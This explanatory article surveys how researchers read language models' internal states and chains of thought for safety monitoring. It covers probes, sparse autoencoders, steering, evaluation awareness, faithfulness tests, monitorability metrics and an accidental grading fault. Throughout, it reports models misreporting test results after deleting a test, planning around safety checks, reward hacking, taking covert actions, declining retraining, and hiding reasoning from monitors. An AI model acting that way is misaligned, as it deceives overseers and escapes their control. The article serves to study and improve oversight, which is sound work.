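A probe gives a single number for something its builders chose to look for, and it may measure something slightly different. Anthropic builds probes for emotion concepts from stories about characters who feel those emotions. It warns that these probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the current passage. A high reading for "desperate" might therefore reflect the user's emotion.

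### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a question in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d, called features, are the same for every input, while the strengths f vary with the input. For any one token nearly all the strengths are zero, so the output is a short list of active features with their strengths. A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

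Anthropic used features to search Mythos Preview's training transcripts for signs of reward hacking, deception and similar problems. Its software flagged a transcript when a relevant feature's peak strength fell in the top 1% of a comparison set. Another model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which Mythos Preview had only read about the concept or was writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched the computer for files on how its work would be scored, and found them. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

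The labels can mislead. In another session, a safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, and the model planned a way around the check. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, although the text at that point mentioned none of these. The labels alone would suggest that the model knew it was doing wrong, but translations of the activations into words indicated that it represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the model's circumvention of a check, not a judgement that this was wrong.

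A dictionary can also lack a feature for a concept, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept. In one case, Mythos Preview had instructions to make five failing tests pass without changing the test files. Its repair broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. In the verbal translations, references to a grader appeared on about 10% of the tokens, but the autoencoder had no active feature for grading, which Anthropic thinks may be because the dictionary was too small. Anthropic also tried and failed to use sparse autoencoders to measure awareness of a grader in a later model, Mythos 5.

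### Steering

Steering is the usual way to test whether a direction matters. Software adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one inhibits it. Researchers compare the resulting behaviour with that of the unmodified model. They also need to compare it with the effect of adding irrelevant directions, because adding any direction may disturb the network. One of Anthropic's controls was the difference between the model's activations on a sentence about a train arriving and on one about a train leaving. If α is too large, the text degenerates. For Mythos Preview, the practical maximum was about a tenth of the normal size of the activations.

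Changing the strength of a feature can have effects contrary to what its label suggests. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the signing credentials and began searching for them in the computer's memory. Inhibiting a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search, and the model went back to ordinary methods. Strengthening the same feature also stopped the search, because the model then called the task unsafe and refused. A researcher who tested only one direction would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the feature does.

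Steering with emotion concepts had similarly surprising results. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Steering towards frustration or paranoia reduced such actions. Anthropic suspects that negative emotion concepts push the model to stop and think, but it proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

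### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary prose. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the one under study. The *verbaliser* takes the activations for one token and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to reduce the average error:

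error = |h − R(z)|², where z is the verbaliser's description of h and R is the reconstructor

They report the result as the share of variation recovered, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation was lost in the translation.

The error formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early trials, some verbalisers gradually began producing garbled text while the error kept falling. The researchers now first train both halves on summaries that another model wrote. This keeps the descriptions in English but introduces unknown biases from the summaries.

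The method is good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

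A second case resembles the coding agent's false report. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that figure. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not before it, so the researchers interpret them as the model registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A separate analysis, which traced how individual features influenced the answer, supported the claim that the model had worked out 491 first and relied on it.

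The descriptions also contain made-up details. One said that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, but the text did not mention it. Researchers can easily catch false statements about the input because they have the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many statements of this kind and found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They could not run the same check on statements about the model's reasoning, and they concede that the verbaliser might infer things that the activations do not contain, because it is itself a language model.

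For example, when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about a plan to retrain it, the model calmly declined to consent but promised not to resist. Descriptions of its internal states at the same tokens included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns against taking this as the model's real attitude, since a conversation about autonomy and retraining could bring up such associations by itself. It adds that the model did not seriously resist in tests.

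The method is also impractical for examining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it generates about 500 tokens of description for each one.

### How often models recognise a test

Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview place the model in invented situations, such as an approaching shutdown or a request to buy enriched uranium on a hidden marketplace. Anthropic discarded conversations whose instructions mentioned testing. In the rest, it found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the turns with clear signs, the model's text did not mention a test, so reading the text alone would not have revealed them.

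Counting by conversation gives a very different figure from the same data. About 29% of conversations had unspoken awareness in at least one turn.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 "16% of the time" on an evaluation of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any one of them referred to a test. The 16% is therefore a share of transcripts, not of descriptions.

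| Model | Material | Counted by | Signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | simulated audits | turn | 7.6% (in the activations, the text or both) |
| Mythos Preview | coding sessions inside Anthropic | turn | 0.3% (activations only) |
| Opus 4.6 | destructive-coding test | transcript | 16% (activations) |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs | transcript | 26% (activations) |
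| Opus 4.6 | coding sessions inside Anthropic | transcript | 4% (activations) |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude.ai conversations | transcript | under 1% (activations) |

The two models' figures are not comparable, and the rule for Opus 4.6 inflates small errors because one false reference to testing among 50 descriptions is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each description had a 0.35% chance of containing such a reference, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.9965⁵⁰, or 16%, of transcripts would count as aware even if the model was never aware. The main evidence against this explanation is that the same procedure flagged far fewer sessions from real use (4%, or two transcripts out of 50, both conversations about designing tests). The rule can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, more transcripts openly mentioned a test than the 50-token sample detected.

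Nobody can observe what a model really believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The researchers conclude that the method can be used to compare tests, but that a reading of 20% does not mean the model has a 20% belief that it is being tested.

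### What happened when researchers inhibited it

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, inhibiting that recognition should make it behave worse. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview by inhibiting three directions, for being tested, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The model mostly became more willing to cooperate with people who wanted to misuse it, with smaller increases in obeying harmful operator instructions and deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the overall rate stayed below that of an unmodified Opus 4.6. Anthropic says these modest increases are in line with its results for previous models, and that it examined Opus 4.6 with the same general method.

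The experiment suggests that ordinary test scores make the model look somewhat better behaved than it is. The inhibition is incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave if it had no suspicion of being tested. On the blackmail test, Anthropic found that steering Opus 4.6 almost eliminated open mentions of a test, while unspoken awareness fell substantially but remained fairly high. The true effect of test awareness could therefore be larger than the measured one. It could also be smaller if the directions represent some general caution as well as recognition of a test, because removing caution would make a model more compliant in any setting.

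### False alarms

Evaluation awareness is fairly common, so a detector for it can make some mistakes and still be right most of the time it flags something. If the 0.3% of turns flagged in real use were all mistakes, and the same error rate held in the audits, only about 4% of the flags in the audits would be false, though Anthropic warns that the error rate may be higher in high-stakes conversations. Deliberate deception is presumably much rarer, and even a good detector for a rare event can be wrong nearly every time it flags one.

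Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains a deliberately false report, and that a detector catches 95% of those sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million sessions:

- 100 contain a false report, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 do not, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are right, which is about 0.9%. In general, if π is the share of bad cases, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of good cases it wrongly flags, then

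share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In this example, at least half the alarms would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one honest session in 10,500. Readers can learn little from a claim that a detector is "95% accurate" unless π and f are also reported.

The same arithmetic applies to the probe that gave 0.90 for the coding agent. If half of its training examples were bad cases, as is common, 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 when half of all cases are bad. If only one case in 10,000 is bad, the same reading means odds of about 9 to 9,999, or a probability below 0.1%.

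A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same rates, it would keep 90 of the 95 correct alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be right. But two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes, such as raising an alarm when a model is only reading a story about deception. The sorting and human review in Anthropic's monitoring are therefore very important, also because a threshold at the top 1% keeps producing flags even if nothing is wrong.

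### Why a model's own account is not a measurement

Asking the coding agent whether it had known that two tests failed would be much easier than reading its internal states, but the same process that produced "all tests passed" would also produce its answer. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded certain answers to such questions. Anthropic adds that a model's statements about itself may repeat phrases from its training data or follow the wording of the question. Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers to questions about its own circumstances with "This is a question".

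Questions about training are even harder for a model to answer reliably. The weights hold no record of training, so a model that describes it is usually drawing on text about how developers train models, or on what its developer taught it to say. Its answer may be correct, but only the training records can confirm that. In 83% of interviews, Mythos Preview raised the concern that training had made its statements about itself unreliable, but that concern is also a statement about itself and is no more reliable than the others.

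Some self-reports can be tested. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in 2025 by steering, in which a researcher adds the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asks the model what it notices. Because the researcher chose the concept, they can check whether the reply is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise the result by saying that models could sometimes name the concept. This is evidence that a report can depend on an internal state and is not always a guess from the conversation. But the reports are far less reliable than a measuring instrument, and a model that can name an artificially added concept may not be able to report the states that arise in ordinary use.

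Later measurements are consistent with this. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its circumstances and compared the emotion in the wording of its answers with the readings of emotion probes. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Squaring them shows that the two measures share between 3% and 21% of their variation. Some of this overlap may arise because the probes respond to the words of the answer.

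Research from July 2026 offers a reason why models could report some of their states and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) looks for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. It uses a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output shifts when each input number shifts slightly. The lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output and averages it over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*). Averaging keeps the activation's general effect on what the model says and removes effects specific to one text.

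The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. The model can report its contents and use them in many ways. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally and fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

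The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, but the practical point doesn't depend on it. If the coding agent wrote "all tests passed" out of habit, because reports of repairs usually end that way, the cause might lie outside the J-space. The agent would then be unable to report the cause accurately, and a lens built to find verbalizable concepts might miss it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar worry about natural language autoencoders, since a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other tools can detect it.

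### Whether the tools are reliable enough for safety claims

The best argument for the tools is that they have led to discoveries researchers could confirm by other means, like the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tools by giving an automated auditor the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in its scoring, and asking the auditor to find the hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Auditors with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, succeeded in less than 3%.

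The same experiment also supports a sceptical view. The auditors with the best tool failed at least 85% of the time on a model built to contain one discoverable secret, so a clean report from such an auditor would be very weak evidence that a model contains no secrets.

Different methods also don't always agree. For Mythos 5, probes supported what the natural language autoencoder indicated about awareness of graders. For Mythos Preview, the evaluation-awareness probe was "somewhat noisy" and correlated only weakly with the verbal descriptions. When two methods disagree, it is hard to tell which one is wrong because nobody can directly observe what they are meant to measure.

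Part of the disagreement is about which kind of error is worse. Probes and sparse autoencoders apply simple operations to the activations, which leaves less room for fabricated findings, but they can miss information that the network stores in more complicated ways. Verbalisers may recover some of that information, but their output is occasionally made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also cite a weakness of sparse autoencoders from earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on a similar auditing task. Auditors in that work succeeded only when the autoencoder had been trained on the data used to corrupt the model, so the tool may have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching that data.

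Today's readings of a model's internal states can support a claim about a single event much better than a claim that a model never does something. "The model represented this action as a rule violation" concerns one event, and several methods, combined with the transcript and a steering experiment, can make it convincing. Supporting "This model does not deceive its users" requires tools that would have found deception if it existed. They could miss it if they have no feature for it, if researchers read the wrong layer, or if the state can't be put into words.

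The readings could also become less reliable if developers train models on them, because training would then reward both better behaviour and activations that the detector misses. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring Mythos Preview, but never used the features directly as a training signal.

Anthropic relies on more than internal readings when it says it is "fairly confident" that it can test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems. Along with the limited effects of steering, it cites realistic data from its internal use and its experience with earlier models after release. Most of the evidence on both sides of the question comes from Anthropic, which built the tools, chose the cases and often used its own models to grade the results. It has published the code for natural language autoencoders and trained versions for several open models, so other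 researchers can test the method on those models. They would need access to Claude's activations to check the findings about Claude.

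## Chain of thought as a partial record of the internal state

A model's answers about itself are weak evidence, but many models also write a chain of thought before they answer, without being asked to explain themselves. Another program can read this text as the model produces it, which takes far fewer resources than translating activations into words. The text is also closer to the computation than a later explanation, because the model uses it to reach its answer.

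### Text that the model writes and then reads

In the notation used earlier, each sampled token y joins the input x for the next step:

x₁ → h₁ → y₁, then x₂ = x₁ + y₁ → h₂ → y₂, and so on

Suppose the coding agent writes "two tests still fail" in its chain of thought. The network outputs those words, and they become part of its input when it writes its report to the programmer.

Writing out its reasoning also lets a model compute for longer. A network with 80 layers performs at most 80 layers of calculation in sequence for each token. Later tokens can use the activations of earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that standard designs cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning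 without a chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought should therefore work best for detecting harms that require complex planning, and may miss simpler ones.

The text can still omit what drove an answer. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information, while the 640,000 activations in the earlier example would take up about 10 million bits at 16 bits each. Much of that is irrelevant to the answer, but the model can do a calculation that fits within its layers without writing any of it down. The prompt also remains in the input throughout, so if the programmer mentions which function she suspects, every later step can use her remark without the model copying it into its reasoning. Training doesn't usually reward completeness either. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning in effect searches for whatever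 reasoning text best helps the model reach a high-scoring answer.

A statement's presence in the chain of thought is therefore more informative than its absence. Suppose an agent falsely reports that its tests pass. If its chain of thought included "Two tests still fail, but I'll report success", that would be strong evidence that the model had represented the failures. If the chain of thought never mentioned them, the investigator would be unsure whether it had.

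### Raw text, summaries and hidden reasoning

A raw chain of thought consists of the tokens as the model wrote them, but users often receive a summary instead. "Hidden reasoning" can mean raw text that the developer can read but keeps from users, as when OpenAI wrote of a "hidden chain of thought" in September 2024. It can also mean computation that takes place only in the activations, which even the developer cannot read as text. The rest of this section uses the phrase only in the second sense.

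*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) compared how much of their models' reasoning companies showed in June 2025. DeepSeek showed everyone the raw reasoning of its R1 model, and Anthropic also showed full reasoning. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a summary. Companies building on OpenAI's o1 model paid for every token of reasoning but at first did not receive even a summary. OpenAI later offered summaries to companies that completed a verification process. External evaluators sometimes see more than customers do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had two days with a version of Astra whose chain of thought was visible. Apollo had no such access to the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's statements about being tested with those of the older GPT-5.5.

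Companies withhold raw reasoning partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. OpenAI also feared that publication would create pressure to clean up the text during training, which could teach a model to stop writing down the thoughts a monitor needs to see. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publication for the same reason. This concern applies much less to sharing raw reasoning confidentially with an evaluator.

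Someone who reads only a summary can miss what mattered because the model may not have written it down or the summary may have left it out. If the coding agent wrote "these two failures look unrelated, ignore them" in its raw text, a summary might include only that it had reviewed the test results. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* found no tool that outsiders could use to check a summary against the full text.

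### Tests of faithfulness

A chain of thought is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the factors that influenced the answer. To measure this, researchers need to know one of those factors in advance, so they usually plant a hint. In April 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and R1 in 39%.

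Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. This is worse than just omitting the hints, because a reader who relies on the text gets a wrong explanation.

Both models are now old, so the percentages describe an early generation of reasoning models. Researchers also disagree about what the percentages measure. At the ACL conference in July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Suppose a hint gives the answer to a geometry problem as 12, and the model finds a valid derivation of 12 that it would otherwise have missed. The derivation does not mention the hint, but it is still part of how the model reached its answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the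 hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

Their argument weakens the claim that three-quarters of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations were misleading. It helps less when an investigator needs to know whether a particular hint, instruction or user opinion influenced an answer, because an explanation can honestly derive the answer and still omit that influence.

### Changing the reasoning to see what it does

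Hint tests show whether a model's chain of thought mentions an influence, but not whether the chain of thought itself affects what the model does next. To test that effect, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited passages in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it might be under evaluation. They measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

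o3 took covert actions more often when researchers removed passages from its chain of thought saying that it might be facing a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. This suggests that o3 behaved better partly because it had written them.

The experiment complements Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, in which researchers inhibited the model's recognition of a test by changing its activations. Both methods have weaknesses. In the o3 experiment, the edited reasoning is text that the model did not write, so o3 may have reacted partly to the edit. The model may also still recognize the test internally after a sentence about it is deleted, so the full effect of evaluation awareness could be larger than the effect of editing the text.

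Newer models often mention tests. Exame describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. The suspicions in real sessions were presumably mistaken, so such statements don't prove that a model can tell a test from real work. OpenAI points out that a mistaken suspicion can still matter, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a toy environment may act carelessly.

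### How OpenAI measures monitorability

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful if it contains enough for a monitor to detect the behaviour in question. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor, usually another language model, receives part of the record of a task and answers a question about what the agent did. Researchers then compare its answer with what they know to be true.

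OpenAI built 13 such evaluations, of three kinds:

- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process* evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask which steps the agent took.
- *Outcome-property* evaluations look for something that researchers can measure in the result, such as reward hacking in a programming task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

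The score combines two rates from the previous section, the share r of positive cases that the monitor catches and the share f of negative cases that it wrongly flags:

score = r × (1 − f)

A monitor that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it wrongly flags every innocent run. The score doesn't account for how rare violations are, so even a high-scoring monitor may raise mostly false alarms in real use.

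In the 2025 results, most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and those that reasoned for longer were easier. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Two large reinforcement-learning runs did not significantly reduce monitorability. OpenAI did find that larger models were harder to monitor. A larger network does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can stay in the activations. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

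OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped most when the monitor could read the reasoning before the model's reply, and less when it saw only the reply. The models' reasoning evidently revealed more than their replies, which is another reason not to rely on a model's own account.

OpenAI used the same suite for GPT-6 Astra and compared three monitors, which saw the model's reasoning, its actions, or both. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its reasoning alone at most reasoning lengths, and also from its reasoning and actions together. It was easier to monitor from its actions alone. In a few tests, it was easier because its final answers more often cited what had actually influenced them. In another, it was easier because Astra concealed a violation less skilfully than Sol did.

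Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra's chain of thought was more often empty or nearly empty, and when it wrote more, the gap mostly closed. Some differences remained. In one health test, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible rationale that didn't mention the influence, much as in Anthropic's hint experiments. On short runs of programming tasks that have no honest solution, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not take the milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor could miss the problem whether or not the wording was meant to hide it.

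### Controllability from March to September 2026

OpenAI also measures *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. The test suite, CoT-Control, pairs ordinary benchmark questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is how often the model complies. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning when asked probably cannot shape it to mislead a monitor.

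In March 2026, OpenAI's models could almost never control their reasoning when instructed to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* recounts that GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noticed its mistake, and then used the word four more times. Across more than 13 models from several companies, scores for this kind of control ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most below 10%. In its post on the measure, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

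Six months later it reported very different results:

| Model | Reported | Length of reasoning | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | March 2026 | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | September 2026 | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

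The March and September figures are not directly comparable. Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, and longer reasoning is harder to control. But OpenAI measured the last three models the same way, and the score rose almost tenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and nearly fourfold from Sol to Astra. It rose on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so it must have worked out the answer in its activations.

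The cause is unclear. In the March study, reinforcement learning had lowered controllability by more than a factor of ten, but in Astra controllability rose during it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training, and quite confident that architecture changes are not responsible. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to complete tasks without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found signs that the length of task Astra could complete without written reasoning had grown about tenfold.

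Others suspect that Astra's design hides its reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) describes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that raises capability and conceals reasoning. Pachocki called the report confused but gave no details. Reading Astra's chain of thought could not settle this dispute, which is about how OpenAI built the model.

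The 60.9% figure measures Astra's ability to disguise its reasoning when a user asks it to, not how often it does so in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks it can complete without written reasoning. This is less reassuring if the range of such tasks keeps growing. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought, even at the highest reasoning settings. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's summary as quoted by thezvi. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

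### When more reasoning made a monitor worse

AISI found a case in which a monitor did much worse when it had more information. GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor in a simulated security exercise and reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when AISI also gave it the full chain of thought, Exame reports.

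OpenAI's system card does not explain the decline or give the number of records, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error. Exame's account also omits the false alarm rate, so the monitor might have become more lenient, missing more violations but wrongly flagging fewer innocent runs. Even with no false alarms, the monitor would score 0.49 on OpenAI's formula, because it caught 49% of violations. The monitor that saw only actions caught 81%, so it would score higher unless it wrongly flagged more than about 40% of innocent runs.

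The monitor may have done worse with the reasoning because it supplied an innocent explanation for actions that looked suspicious by themselves. OpenAI saw something similar in its sabotage tests, where a monitor with the full record accepted Astra's description of a harmful change as a permitted one. AISI also raises the risk that models from the same family may share blind spots. Being from the same family cannot fully explain the result, because the same monitor did far better without the reasoning, but it might make a monitor more easily persuaded by the monitored model's arguments.

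A monitor from another company would help to test this idea, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also left it unclear whether the 51% reflects a general problem with reading Astra's reasoning or a problem with letting one Astra model judge another.

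The evidence that reading the reasoning helps is broader. In OpenAI's 2025 study, it helped in almost all of the 24 test environments. Exame also mentions work at the ICML conference in which the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor of actions alone had missed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the research organisations Redwood Research and METR investigated. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the chain-of-thought transcripts, according to Infobae. But his team already knew that the agents had done something wrong and wanted to find out how and why. A monitor has to decide whether anything is wrong, so a persuasive excuse can do more damage.

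The value of the reasoning also depends on how much the actions reveal. A model that deliberately does badly on a test may act the same as one that lacks the ability, and only the reasoning may distinguish them. The coding agent's false report, however, is visible in the log, where two failed tests are followed by "all tests passed". This is enough to flag the session, and any explanation in the chain of thought could only make a monitor more forgiving.

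A developer could run one monitor that checks only actions and another that also reads the reasoning, and send a session for review if either raises an alarm. On AISI's records, that pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations. It would also raise more false alarms than either monitor alone, since reviewers would receive those from both.

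## Why each kind of information is needed to interpret the other

When a monitor finds nothing suspicious, how much reassurance that gives depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has learned to deceive its users. She examines its activations or its chain of thought and gets a clean reading, meaning no sign of deception. If an honest model gives a clean reading 95% of the time and a deceptive one 20% of the time, the probability of deception falls to

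(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Now suppose the developer rewarded clean readings during training, so that a deceptive model would give them 90% of the time. The same formula gives 9.5%, so she learns almost nothing from the reading. The numbers are invented, but the reading could be identical in both cases, and she would need the training record to know which calculation to use. Anthropic's statement that it never used features directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview is therefore part of the evidence for what those features show.

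Training records show what the developer rewarded, not what the model learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits would have earned the same reward, so the reward records could not show which one the agent had learned. To find out, someone has to move the coin or examine the agent.

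### OpenAI's accidental grading of the chain of thought

In reinforcement learning, the scores often come from a *grader*, another language model that reads a transcript of each attempt. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had also seen the chain of thought of the models they were scoring. If y is the visible work and c is the chain of thought, the intended reward was r(y). The affected graders may have given something closer to

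r(y) + ε·g(c)

where g(c) is the grader's reaction to the reasoning and ε is the strength of its influence on the score.

Suppose the coding agent falsely reports in two attempts that all tests passed. In one, its chain of thought includes "two tests still fail, but I'll report success". A grader that reads this sentence may give that attempt a lower score than the other. Training then makes the sentence less likely, but this reward could lead the model either to report honestly or to keep reporting falsely and leave the sentence out.

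Google has measured something like the second outcome. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought and was not part of any product. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but vocabulary related to hacking became 61% less frequent, so anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

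OpenAI found its own fault by scanning the records of earlier training runs with software it had built to detect this kind of grading. A post on the community site Skool, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, and GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

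The records could not show whether the fault had done any damage, so OpenAI looked for it in several ways:

- It compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- It measured monitorability over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
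- It ran separate experiments with deliberate pressure on the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the pressure was not enough to change the properties OpenAI examined.

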